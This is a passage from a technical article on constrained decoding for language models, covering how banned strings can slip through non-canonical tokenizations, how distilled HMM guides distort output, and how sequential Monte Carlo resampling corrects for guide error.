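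Invalid bytes are also a problem if the software that displays the text drops them. The Unicode standard warns against dropping them because the text on either side then joins up and can take on a new meaning. For example, if "gold" is banned and a stray byte falls between "go" and "ld", the automaton finds no match, but the displayed text reads "gold". Requiring valid UTF-8 prevents this. An automaton with nine states can check that the bytes are valid, and a developer can intersect it with the ban. Its only accepting state is the one between characters, so look-ahead also keeps the text from ending partway through a character.

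### Capitals and look-alike characters

Lifting covers every way to produce a given string of bytes, but "Gold" and "GOLD" are different strings. A ban on "gold" can ignore case without extra states, because the capital and small forms of each letter can share a transition. Five states cover all 16 capitalizations. Ignoring case can block too much, though. If an importer bans "Turkey" as a country of origin, the ban would also block "turkey" when it means the bird.

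Unicode can encode "é" either as a single two-byte character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, with the bytes 65, CC and 81. The two look the same on screen, so the path in the automaton for "café" has to fork after "caf" to cover both. Some letters of different alphabets also look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o". Firestone and colleagues point out that every tokenizer gives such look-alikes different tokens, because their bytes differ.

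A program can find every token spelling automatically from the vocabulary, but people have to decide which variants count as the same word. They can apply the same normalisation rules as the receiving software, such as ignoring case or treating accented and unaccented letters as the same. The automaton then has to accept or reject text based on its normalised form.

### How a ban makes rare spellings common

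Even a spelling that appears once in ten thousand texts can become much more likely when the decoder blocks a more common one. When a decoder blocks a token with probability q, rescaling multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/(1 − q). The other tokens become ten times as likely if the blocked token had a probability of 90%, and a thousand times as likely if it had a probability of 99.9%.

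Suppose the shop's assistant has written "This ring is made of", and the model gives "gold" a probability of 0.99, "silver" 0.0098 and "g" 0.0002. (These numbers are invented, and spaces are left out.) After "g", it writes "old" 90% of the time. Without a ban, the assistant writes g + old in 0.018% of cases. If the decoder blocks only the token "gold", the probability of "g" rises to 2%, and the assistant writes g + old in 1.8% of cases.

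Look-ahead doesn't help if its automaton has the same gap. The automaton allows g + old, so the guide doesn't penalize "g" for leading to it. The lifted automaton blocks "old" after "g". With it, a perfect look-ahead would also give "g" only a 10% chance of leading to an allowed text, which lowers its share from 2% to 0.2%.

The measurements for "Hello, world" allow a similar calculation with real probabilities. Among GPT-2 texts that begin with "Hello, worl", removing the canonical spelling of "Hello, world" and rescaling the rest raises the spelling with Hell + o from about 0.002% to 0.13%, a factor of 56. The continuation "worldwide", a single token that also contains the string "world", rises from 0.7% to 39%. In a real conversation, some of the freed probability would go to different words, so these figures overstate how often the banned text would return.

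The effect can be strongest when the usual spelling has several tokens. A ban on the two-token sequence for "snowing" acts only after the model has written the first token. By then, there may be few sensible alternatives to the blocked second token, and smaller tokens such as "i" or "in" can lead to the same word. Top-p sampling removes many rare spellings if the decoder applies it after the ban. In the ring example with p = 0.95, it would keep only "silver". Top-p sampling can't remove all the rare spellings if they hold most of the probability left after the ban.

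It also matters how often a model finishes a rare spelling once it has started one. *Broken Tokens?* describes language models as robust to non-canonically tokenized input, which suggests that many would continue "g" with "old". GPT-2 was sometimes less reliable. When Vieira and colleagues gave it "Hello, worl", with the last letter as a separate token, its most likely continuation produced the misspelling "worlwide".

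None of these studies measured how often a banned word still appears through a different token sequence. A developer can measure this in their own system by decoding each finished output as a whole and searching it for the banned string. A correct automaton would never let the string through, so even one match means the specification has an error. People may also look for such gaps deliberately, so they are worth closing even if they are rare in ordinary use.

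### Allowing only canonical spellings

Another approach is to block every non-canonical spelling, whether or not it contains a banned word. For BPE, Vieira and colleagues prove that a partial token sequence can be extended to a canonical one exactly when it is canonical itself. The decoder can therefore test each candidate sequence by converting it to text and tokenizing that text again. If the tokens differ, the candidate isn't canonical. Vieira and colleagues also give a faster test that reuses work from earlier steps.

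In the "gold" example, this rule blocks "old" after "g", because the tokenizer would have produced the single token "gold". Banning that token would then block the word when it stands alone, but not inside longer words, whose canonical spelling may split the text at different points. For instance, GPT-2 has one token for "than" and another for "thanks", so banning the first still allows the same four letters in the second. Banning a string therefore requires the lifted automaton with or without this rule.

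The canonical rule is still worth adding because training text is always canonical, so any probability the model gives to other spellings is wasted. Let Z be the probability that the model's output is canonical. Vieira and colleagues prove that conditioning on canonical text brings the model closer to the true distribution of tokenized text, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence by exactly −log₂ Z bits. If 90% of outputs are canonical, the reduction is 0.15 bits per text. Exact conditioning requires either look-ahead or sampling until an output is canonical, which takes 1/Z attempts on average. Masking non-canonical tokens step by step takes less computation but is only approximate, for the same reason as with other constraints.

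However, the rule excludes spellings that the model uses. In their paper on character-level models, Vieira and colleagues tested four open models on Wikipedia text and found that the text had a noticeably higher probability when they summed over many spellings than when they counted only the canonical one. To preserve the model's distribution over readable text, a decoder should count all allowed spellings.

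Allowing all token spellings of a string, instead of only the canonical one, may not change the output when the canonical one is available. Xu and Bouyarmane asked Qwen3-8B to pick a tool name from lists of 500 to 5,000 names, with 100 samples for each of four list sizes. The outputs were identical in all 400 cases whether the decoding tree allowed all spellings or only canonical ones.

That result is weak evidence about bans. The decoder always chose the most probable token, so a spelling with a probability of 2% would never have appeared. More importantly, the decoder could use the canonical spelling of every name on the list, whereas a leaky ban removes exactly that spelling. Xu and Bouyarmane describe the result as evidence for their benchmarks, not as a guarantee.

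Combining the canonical rule with a ban and a required format can leave the decoder without an allowed token, as any combination of separate masks can. *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* (Nidhögg, 2026) shows how to prevent this when a finite automaton, called a verifier, can check the tokenizer's choices. The verifier reads each byte together with a bit that is 1 if a token ends there and another follows. For the word "gold", the spelling g + old has the bits 1000, go + ld has 0100, and the single token gold has 0000. If the single token is the tokenizer's canonical spelling, the verifier accepts only 0000 for this word.

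Canonical BPE and WordPiece, another common tokenizer, both have such a verifier. Nidhögg proves that restricting the text to any pattern a finite automaton can express, such as one that excludes a banned string, again gives a tokenization rule with a verifier. A mask computed from this verifier always leaves an acceptable completion, but it doesn't limit the completion's length, so enforcing a token limit still requires a budget-aware table.

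The same methods can decide whether two tokenizers always split text in the same places and, if not, find a string that they split differently. This is useful when a developer switches to a new version of a model, because a ban stored as a list of token sequences may no longer match what the new tokenizer produces. A ban stored as a byte automaton stays the same, and the developer only has to convert it to a token automaton again using the new vocabulary.

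## How distillation error changes the output

A correct automaton keeps a banned string out of the text even if the guide model's probabilities are completely wrong, but errors in those probabilities change how often each allowed text appears. In bad cases, the decoder avoids harmless words or stops mid-sentence.

### Fitting the guide to samples

Distillation begins with the language model writing millions of samples, usually short ones. A training program then fits the HMM's three tables to them. The samples contain tokens but no hidden states, so the program can't simply count how often each state emits each token. The standard solution is expectation–maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps:

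1. Using the current tables, run the forward and backward algorithms over each sample to find the probability of every hidden state at every position.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts and set the tables to the resulting frequencies. The new probability that state z emits token v is the expected number of times z emitted v, divided by the expected number of times the model was in z.

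In the three-token example, state A emits x six times as often as state B, and the guide is equally likely to start in either state. Based on the first token alone, EM therefore counts an x at the start of a sample as 0.86 of an emission from A and 0.14 of one from B. Later tokens can change this split. A round of EM never makes the samples less likely under the HMM, but repeated rounds can converge to tables that aren't the best possible.

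Zhang and colleagues noted when they introduced GeLaTo that making the samples as likely as possible under the HMM also minimises the HMM's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the language model. The table shows the size of some guides. The most recent, *Meta-Ctrl*, generates plans.

| System | Hidden states | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo (2023) | 4,096 | 8 million, 0.2 million new ones in each of 40 rounds |
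| Ctrl-G with TULU2-7B (2024) | 32,768 | 5 million |
| TRACE (2025) | 4,096 | 10 million |
| Meta-Ctrl (2026) | 128 | up to 1 million for each benchmark and module |

Sampling can take longer than training the HMM. For TRACE's guide to GPT-2-large, Yidou-Weng and colleagues needed about 18 hours to draw the samples and 2 hours for training, on a single graphics card. A developer does both steps once per language model.

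The guide learns only the kind of text that the samples contain. Ctrl-G usually samples without a prompt so that the guide doesn't specialise in one task. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* instead uses 1,000 continuations of each of 2,000 prefixes from a mathematics dataset, and reports that letting the HMM overfit to this material improved control. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) falls between these approaches, with training prompts that have the same format as the test tasks but different objects and locations.

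A school's recipe assistant is also a narrow application, so its guide should probably be trained on recipes the assistant writes under its real instructions. Those recipes already reflect any instruction to avoid peanut butter.

### What a hidden state can carry

A transformer can use any earlier token directly. In an HMM, the text so far can influence the rest only through the current hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the mutual information between these two parts of the text is therefore at most log₂ h bits, where h is the number of hidden states. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. The bound holds because the text so far can't reveal more about the continuation than it reveals about the hidden state, and a variable with h possible values holds at most log₂ h bits.

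A guide with 4,096 hidden states can carry at most 12 bits of information from earlier text to later text, and one with 32,768 can carry at most 15. If an order confirmation starts with a random four-digit number and repeats it at the end, carrying the number across takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, so the smaller guide can't do it reliably even if it stores nothing else. Each extra bit doubles the number of hidden states and quadruples the size of the transition table.

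The guide can underestimate the risk of a forbidden phrase when that risk depends on something far back in the text. For example, a recipe that lists peanuts and butter as ingredients may be more likely to produce the forbidden phrase twenty lines later. If the guide's hidden state no longer contains information about the ingredients by then, its estimate will be too low.

Trained HMMs can also fall well short of the limit. Distinguishing "coach" from "employee" takes only one bit, yet the standard HMM's predictions barely changed when "employee" replaced "coach" in "they fired the coach after just one".

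### A guide without memory

The three-token example shows how a poor fit changes the output. Suppose the language model chooses its first token as before, with probabilities 0.5 for x, 0.2 for y and 0.3 for e, and then continues exactly as the two-state HMM would. In that case, the two-state guide's look-ahead is correct.

Suppose we replace the two-state HMM with a one-state HMM that always emits x, y and e with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. These match the frequencies of the two-state HMM's first tokens, but the one-state HMM's predictions don't depend on earlier tokens. In the two-state model, an x makes another x more likely, and y follows x only 20% of the time. The one-state guide gives a probability of 0.35 that y comes next, and 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 that a second x comes next, followed by y. Its look-ahead for x is therefore 1 − 0.35 − 0.1225 = 0.5275, instead of the correct 0.718.

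| First token | Correct look-ahead | One-state look-ahead | Correct probability | With the one-state guide | Masking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.718 | 0.528 | 0.435 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.938 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| e | 0.928 | 0.878 | 0.337 | 0.375 | 0.3 |

The one-state guide underestimates all three look-aheads. Rescaling would cancel the error if they were all too low by the same factor, but it doesn't because the estimate is 27% too low for x and only 5% or 6% too low for the others.

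The total variation distance from the correct first-token distribution is 0.06. Over complete texts it is 0.066, compared with 0.072 for masking alone. The guide makes x too unlikely, by almost as much as masking makes it too likely. A one-state guide with probabilities of 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25 would already do worse than masking. None of these decoders writes "x y".

### How the errors build up

To see how errors combine over a longer text, let g be the guide's look-ahead. At each step, the decoder multiplies the language model's probability for the chosen token by g after that token, and divides by the total of all the weights. Multiplying these terms over a whole allowed text and comparing the result with the correct probability gives

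decoder's probability / correct probability = C × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

rₜ = g(text before token t) / Σ p(v | text before token t) × g(text before token t, v), summing over all tokens v

C is p(α) / p_hmm(α), which is the same for every text. The numerator of rₜ is the look-ahead after the next token, averaged over the guide's probabilities for that token. The denominator is the same average taken over the language model's probabilities. The factor rₜ is therefore 1 when the two models give the next token the same probabilities, and also when the look-ahead is the same for every next token.

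For texts that begin "x x", the one-state guide gives these factors:

| Token | g before it | Average g after it, using the language model's probabilities | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.755 | 0.703 | 1.07 |
| Second, after x | 0.528 | 0.625 | 0.84 |
| Third, after x x | 0.650 | 0.836 | 0.78 |

C is 0.825 / 0.755, or 1.09. The product of all four numbers is 0.77, so the decoder begins 19.5% of its texts with "x x" when it should begin 25.3% that way.

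Because the factors multiply, small errors can become large. If each factor is 1.01, a text of 64 tokens becomes 1.9 times as likely, before counting C. Factors above and below 1 can also cancel. With a plain ban, most steps add little error because nearly all candidate tokens are about equally safe. The few steps where a forbidden phrase could begin or continue matter most.

If the guide's relative error were at most ε at every step, summing the errors over steps as before would bound the total variation distance by nε. But neither distillation nor Sun and Meel's theorems provide such an ε. The factors are easy to compute during generation because they depend only on the guide and the language model's next-token probabilities. A decoder that writes several drafts can use such weights to favour those it produces too rarely. Dang and colleagues correct for an imperfect guide this way.

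### Overconfident guidance

Maximum likelihood training optimizes the HMM to generate text on its own, but the decoder uses it only to correct another model. In *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether this training also makes the HMM better at correction. TPMs, or tractable probabilistic models, are models such as HMMs that allow this kind of exact calculation. The researchers used TRACE, which weights each token by its expected score, in this case for being non-toxic.

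TRACE can exaggerate that score c by a guidance strength a:

c′ = cᵃ / (cᵃ + (1 − c)ᵃ)

At strength 1, the scores don't change. At strength 5, the scores after "It's a pain" change from 0.1 to 0.00002 for "in" and from 0.8 to 0.999 for "to", which nearly rules out "in". Raising the strength also magnifies errors in the scores. If the correct score for "in" were 0.3, strength 5 would turn it into 0.014, more than 800 times the value the decoder used.

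Liu and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to choosing evenly among 30 tokens at every step. High values usually mean unnatural text, although repetitive text can score very low. With the 4,096-state HMM from TRACE, increasing the strength from 1 to 5 raised the average perplexity from 36.7 to 206.6. With a 2,048-state HMM trained for likelihood by gradient descent, it rose from 38.0 to 656.7. Toxicity fell, but the text was no longer usable.

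In one example, the language model gives a high probability to the word "arena". The HMM overestimates the chance that "of bloodshed" comes next and underestimates the chance of harmless continuations, so the decoder writes a comma instead. With a less extreme guide, it writes "arena" and still avoids "of bloodshed".

### The end-of-text trap

Part of the problem comes from the end-of-text tokens that pad short samples to full length. An HMM trained on these samples can learn a separate hidden state for the padding. This state always emits end-of-text and never transitions to another state.

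Liu and colleagues computed the expected non-toxicity of the next 32 tokens from each hidden state. In the HMM from TRACE, the average over states was 0.069, but the end-of-text state scored 1.000 because a finished text can't become toxic. A token likely to lead to that state is therefore rated far safer than one that continues the sentence, so strong guidance ends texts too early. The HMM also stays in some other states for many tokens. One state that emits capital initials transitions to itself with probability 0.965, for an average stay of about 29 tokens, and scores 0.406.

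Even with a perfect guide, conditioning on non-toxicity would favour shorter texts somewhat, so a high score for stopping isn't wrong in itself. The harm comes from scoring everything else too low by comparison. A ban also favours stopping, since a text that ends without the forbidden string has a look-ahead of exactly 1. A guide that overestimates the danger of continuing would make a recipe assistant more likely to stop early, even though the hard guarantee would still hold.

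### Training against the language model's probabilities

Liu and colleagues tried two objectives that use the language model's own probabilities. One, the reverse-KL objective, has the HMM generate texts and the language model score them. Writing q for the HMM, training maximises the average over the HMM's texts of

log p(text) − (1 + β) log q(text)

This objective penalises the HMM for writing texts that the language model finds improbable, whereas ordinary likelihood training penalises it for giving low probability to texts that the language model writes. With the objective's penalty alone, the HMM could do well by generating a narrow range of sentences that the language model finds probable, so the term with β (0.3 in the main experiment) rewards variety. Liu and colleagues started from an HMM already trained for likelihood and stopped early, after five rounds, when the average expected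 non-toxicity of the hidden states was 0.058. With 100 rounds of training, it dropped to 0.001.

The other objective takes texts written by the language model and minimises the squared error

(log q(text) − log p(text))²

Likelihood training always rewards the HMM for making an observed text more probable, even if the HMM already gives it a higher probability than the language model does. The squared error instead penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

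At strength 3, the reverse-KL guide produced text with an average perplexity of 27.5, and the squared-error guide 26.5. Failures also became much rarer:

| Training objective | Hidden states | Three words or fewer | Nothing but end-of-text | Perplexity above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, by EM | 4,096 | 6.45% | 1.33% | 0.86% |
| Reverse KL | 4,096 | 0.34% | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Likelihood, by gradient descent | 2,048 | 6.55% | 1.48% | 0.84% |
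| Squared error | 2,048 | 0.47% | 0.35% | 0.22% |

Among HMMs of the same size, only the training objective differs much, so size can't explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues also trained 512-state HMMs with every objective. In the next table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means the HMM predicts held-out text better.

| Training objective, 512 states | Held-out log-likelihood | Toxicity of output | Perplexity of output |
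|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, by EM | −6.09 | 0.149 | 7,355 |
| Likelihood, by gradient descent | −6.11 | 0.147 | 55.7 |
| Squared error | −6.12 | 0.153 | 27.3 |
| Reverse KL | −6.76 | 0.158 | 29.4 |

The HMM with the best likelihood gave by far the worst text. The 7,355 is a mean, so a few extremely improbable outputs may account for most of it. Still, the HMMs in the first three rows predict text almost equally well but guide it very differently. At this size, the new objectives lead to slightly more toxic text, but they allow stronger guidance before the text breaks down.

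Likelihood is a reasonable way to track an HMM's progress within a training run, but a poor way to choose between HMMs with different objectives. The earlier results that seem to conflict with these each came from following a single HMM through one training run, during which it got better at nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues generated sentences with GeLaTo's HMM at different stages of its training, and the BLEU scores rose along with the HMM's likelihood. Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that toxicity fell as TRACE's HMM improved.

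Liu and colleagues experimented only on toxicity in GPT-2-large's text, using HMMs trained on 32-token samples. A decoder enforcing a ban normally uses strength 1, where the likelihood-trained guides did the least damage.

### Letting the transformer estimate the hidden state

Another way to improve the guide is to give it better information about the text so far. A decoder uses an HMM for two separate jobs, estimating the current hidden state from the past and summing over possible futures. Only the sum over futures needs the HMM's simple structure. LTLA, short for Learning to Look Ahead, is the system in which Yidou-Weng and colleagues assign the other job to the language model:

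q(continuation | text so far) = Σ q_net(z | text so far) × q_hmm(continuation | z), summing over hidden states z

GPT-2-large already computes a list of 1,280 numbers that represent the text so far. LTLA adds one linear layer that converts them into a probability for each hidden state of the HMM. Training adjusts this layer and the HMM together and leaves GPT-2 unchanged. It splits each 32-token sample at a random point and makes the second part more likely given the first.

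LTLA estimates the hidden state from the numbers GPT-2 has already computed for the text so far, then accounts for each candidate token with one ordinary HMM update. Estimating the hidden state afresh for each candidate would mean running GPT-2 about 50,000 times per step. The table of look-ahead values for each hidden state and automaton state works as before, so the program can still prepare it in advance. Forbidden tokens still get zeros. Decoding takes 14% longer than with the language model alone.

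The new estimate distinguishes the coach from the employee. After "coach", "season" and "game" become clearly more likely. Next-token perplexity fell by 60% compared with a standard HMM, but perplexity over whole continuations fell by only 10–15%. The first few tokens depend most on the text just before them, while predictions further ahead rely on the HMM alone. The log₂ h limit still applies, because the estimate passes through the same hidden states. Adding a small transformer layer or retraining GPT-2 along with the HMM improved the predictions further but took more computation.

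### From better predictions to better text

On CommonGen's required keywords, Yidou-Weng and colleagues report a BLEU-4 score of 32.1 for LTLA and 29.0 for a standard HMM. The 29.0 is from GeLaTo, and Ctrl-G's larger standard HMM had already reached 31.5. On the development set, the linear layer raised the score from 30.3 to 31.1, and the extra transformer layer raised it to 32.0. With a shorter length limit, the transformer layer scored slightly below the standard HMM. The clearest gain was in the worst outputs, where the linear layer reduced the highest perplexity of any sentence from 1,570 to 672.

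In the LTLA paper's detoxification results, the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 means that the share of prompts that produced any toxic text fell from 25.4% to 1.5%. The paper's introduction calls this measure average toxicity and a later passage calls it maximum toxicity, but the same 0.254 appears in TRACE's results for unguided GPT-2-large. There, Yidou-Weng and colleagues generate 25 continuations for each prompt and count the prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more for toxicity. A separate measure averages each prompt's highest score among the 25 continuations.

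| Decoder for GPT-2-large | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25.4% | 0.385 | 25.6 |
| TRACE, standard HMM | 1.6% | 0.163 | 29.8 |
| LTLA | 1.5% | 0.152 | 29.8 |

The standard HMM already achieved nearly all of the reduction. Much better next-token predictions lowered the share of such prompts by only another tenth of a percentage point. For this task, the guide was perhaps no longer the main source of error. The toxicity classifier is very simple, and a better guide can't correct its mistakes.

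LTLA can also use information that a standard HMM can't, such as an image. In a test with captions for hateful memes, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B had an average highest toxicity of 0.249. A prompt to avoid hateful language lowered this to 0.224, and LTLA combined with such a prompt lowered it to 0.188. Perplexity rose from 2.5 with the prompt alone to 3.6 with both.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also generated 1,000-token continuations with GPT-2-large, using a guide with a 128-token look-ahead. Guidance lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156, while perplexity stayed at about 13.7. The guide's errors therefore didn't make the longer texts less fluent, though they could still have changed which fluent texts the decoder produced.

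## Correcting the guide by resampling several drafts

Better training reduces a guide's errors but doesn't remove them. A decoder can also correct for them by generating several drafts and comparing each finished draft's probability under the language model with the probability that the decoder would generate it. This comparison shows which texts the decoder generates too often, so it can favour the others.

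### Weighting finished drafts

The distribution that the decoder draws from is called the proposal, written q here. It can be plain masking or a guide's reweighted probabilities. Importance sampling draws N drafts from q and gives each acceptable draft the weight

w = p(text) / q(text)

Unacceptable drafts get zero. The decoder then outputs one of the N drafts, with chances proportional to their weights.

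Masking makes the weights easy to compute. At each step, the decoder divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, so a draft's weight is the product of these totals. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the decoder computes the totals anyway.

In the toast sentence, the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.05 after "peanut" and 1 after "jam". If the decoder writes one draft with "peanut paste" and one with jam, their weights are 0.05 and 1, so it outputs "peanut paste" only 5% of the time. But in 36% of cases both drafts begin with "peanut", so the decoder outputs "peanut paste" whichever draft it picks. Overall, it outputs "peanut paste" 38% of the time, which is better than the 60% from a single masked draft but far from the correct 7%.

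The guide with a look-ahead of 0.2 proposes "peanut" 23% of the time, so fewer of its drafts need correcting. The weights are 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.23 = 0.13 for "peanut paste" and 0.4 / 0.77 = 0.52 for a draft with jam. The table shows how often each decoder outputs "peanut paste".

| Drafts | Masking as proposal | Guide as proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 23% |
| 2 | 38% | 12% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |
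| Unlimited | 7% | 7% |

### Dropping weak drafts along the way

Importance sampling wastes work on drafts that go wrong early, because it compares them only at the end. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares them during writing. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to large language models, at a cost similar to that of beam search. It keeps N partial texts, known as particles, and repeats three steps:

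1. Extend each draft by one token drawn from the proposal.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by a factor for the new token.
3. Resample: draw N drafts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then give them all equal weight.

The factor in step 2 is

[φ(x₁…xₜ) / φ(x₁…xₜ₋₁)] / q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The potential φ scores partial texts. Its score for a finished text must be proportional to p(text | α), but a developer can choose the earlier scores freely. Without resampling, the earlier scores cancel when the factors are multiplied, so the product equals the importance weight up to a constant factor.

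Many systems resample only when the weights become very unequal. Loula and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is N when the weights are equal and 1 when a single draft has all the weight. They resample when it falls below a threshold such as N/3. Resampling can leave several copies of the same draft, which then diverge as the decoder draws new tokens. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes the resampled set as less diverse but usually more representative of the target.

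A poor potential can make resampling harmful. Suppose the guide has proposed "peanut" in one draft and "jam" in another, and φ is simply the language model's probability. The weights are then 0.6 / 0.23 = 2.6 and 0.4 / 0.77 = 0.52. Resampling would favour "peanut" five to one, even though its most likely continuation at the next token is forbidden. If φ also includes the guide's look-ahead, both weights are 0.52, so resampling favours neither draft. After the next token, the weight of "peanut paste" falls to 0.13.

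The best potential is the language model's probability times the true look-ahead probability. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this choice minimises the variance of the weights but is generally intractable, so developers design a substitute by hand or train one. An HMM guide is one such substitute.

When both the proposal and the potential use a guide's look-ahead, each step's weight factor is 1/rₜ, where rₜ is the distortion factor from the error analysis of the one-state guide. For texts that begin "x x", the three weight factors are 0.93, 1.19 and 1.29, and their product is 1.42. The average weight over all drafts is 1.09, so the share of these texts rises by a factor of 1.42/1.09 = 1.30, from 19.5% to the correct 25.3%.

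### What more drafts guarantee

As N grows, the output distribution converges to p(text | α), if the proposal can produce every acceptable text that the language model can. This target uses the language model's probabilities, not the guide's. But Sun and Meel point out that SMC methods generally lack a proof that they reach a chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

The hard guarantee doesn't depend on the number of drafts, N. A budget-aware mask or a guide's table keeps every draft acceptable, and resampling only copies or drops drafts.

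With a fixed number of drafts, accuracy depends on the proposal and the potential. Loula and colleagues note that the number of drafts importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the proposal. A divergence of 10, measured with natural logarithms, would require roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, drafts.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for SMC that draws tokens from the unmodified language model and uses an estimated look-ahead only for the weights. For texts of n tokens, the total variation distance from the target is at most

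n × √(C × (1 + D) / N)

C is the largest factor by which exact conditioning raises any next-token probability. D bounds the chi-squared divergence between the correct distributions over partial texts and those that the estimated look-ahead implies. Chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. A perfect look-ahead makes D zero.

In the toast sentence, conditioning raises the probability of "paste" after "peanut" from 0.05 to 1, so C is 20. Even with a perfect look-ahead, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 8,000 drafts for two tokens. With C = 2 and 64 tokens, it takes 819,200 drafts. The method probably needs far fewer than that, but Golowich and colleagues also prove that some dependence on length is unavoidable, since even with a perfect look-ahead and C = 2, this form of SMC needs on the order of √n drafts for n tokens for its error to become small.

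A decoder that multiplies each next-token probability by a perfect look-ahead samples exactly with a single draft. SMC here does not, because it corrects badly chosen tokens only by resampling among drafts, which adds random error at every step. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by accepting or rejecting each proposed token according to its look-ahead, independently of the other drafts, so their variant is exact with one draft if the look-ahead is perfect. A good look-ahead is therefore more useful in the proposal than in the weights alone.

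If the look-ahead is imperfect, the number of drafts needed again depends on the length n. When its estimates may be wrong by a factor of up to about 20, any method that selects drafts without using later scores needs at least on the order of log n / log log n drafts.

In experiments with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, Golowich and colleagues found that sampling error fell as the number of drafts rose from 2 to 128, and was lower with more accurate look-ahead. But on mathematics problems, the model often gave more correct answers when the look-ahead was less accurate. The researchers suspect that harsher scores remove wrong solutions more effectively, even if they also remove some kinds of correct ones. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a decoder samples from the right distribution.

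Practitioners often use a small number of drafts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which uses SMC to combine the predictions of several models, reports that the approximation improved little beyond about 10 to 25 drafts.

### Multiplying the automaton and the guide

Dang and colleagues build a proposal and a potential from an HMM guide and a finite automaton. They first rewrite the automaton as an HMM whose hidden states are the automaton's edges. The transition table has a 1 wherever one edge ends in the state where the next begins, and the emission table has a 1 wherever an edge allows a token. All other entries are 0. The "peanut butter" automaton has four edges that avoid the dead state, so its HMM has four hidden states. The edge from "no part of the phrase pending" to "last token was peanut" emits only "peanut".

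A row of these entries can add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities. The product of the entries along a path is 1 if the path is valid for the text and 0 if it isn't. The sum of these products over all paths that start correctly and end in an accepting state is the number of accepting paths for that text. In a DFA, this number is 1 if the text is acceptable and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying two HMMs over the same tokens gives a third. Each hidden state of the product pairs an edge with one of the guide's hidden states, and each entry in its tables is the product of one entry from each HMM. With a DFA, the product distribution is p_hmm(text | α), the guide conditioned on the constraint, which is also what Ctrl-G computes.

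A full transition table for the product of h guide states and m automaton edges would have (hm)² entries. Dang and colleagues avoid building it by applying the guide's table and then the automaton's, which takes on the order of h²m + hm² operations per position. For 1,024 guide states and 1,000 edges, that is about 500 times fewer operations than the full table has entries.

The resulting proposal is a weighted geometric mean of two next-token distributions, rescaled to add up to one:

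q(v | text so far) ∝ p(v | text so far)ʷ × p_hmm(v | text so far, α)¹⁻ʷ

GeLaTo used the same kind of mean, with w and 1 − w exchanged. Here the exponent w is a setting to tune, and SMC's weights correct for the mismatch. The potential is

φ(text so far) = p(text so far) × p_hmm(α | text so far)

After the last token, the look-ahead in this formula is 1 or 0, so the guide's errors disappear from the score.

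An NFA complicates both uses because the product counts each text once per accepting path. "Alice Bob Bob Alice", for example, has two accepting paths and gets twice the probability it should have. The product still works as a proposal with several drafts, because dividing by q removes the extra factor. Suppose there are only two acceptable texts, equally likely under the language model, one with two accepting paths and the other with one. A single draft is the two-path text 67% of the time. With two weighted drafts, the chance of choosing that text falls to 59%, and it approaches the correct 50% as drafts are added.

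If the decoder used the path count as a potential throughout, the count would remain in the final score, and adding more drafts would make the results converge to the wrong distribution. The decoder therefore has to replace the count with 1 for finished texts.

### Accuracy and running time

Dang and colleagues tested the proposal on the same 1,000 function-calling tasks they used to test their budget-aware mask, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An answer counted as correct if it called the right function with the right arguments. The table shows accuracy for calls in JSON.

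| Proposal | 2 drafts | 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Guide with 1,024 hidden states | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| Guide with 16,384 hidden states | 69.2% | 71.6% |

With the larger guide, accuracy rose from 66.5% with one draft to 70.5% with four and 71.5% with eight, where it had nearly levelled off. The larger guide's lead over the smaller one shrank from 0.6 points at two drafts to 0.1 at sixteen. With 1,000 tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they fit the theory that more drafts make up for a worse guide. Ordinary masking left some answers unfinished at the token limit, which explains part of its lower accuracy and has nothing to do with probabilities.

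The second test used 500 questions from Spider, a benchmark for writing database queries in SQL. The constraint was an NFA and the guide had 1,024 hidden states. A query counted as correct if it returned the right result.

| Proposal | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Guide and automaton | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

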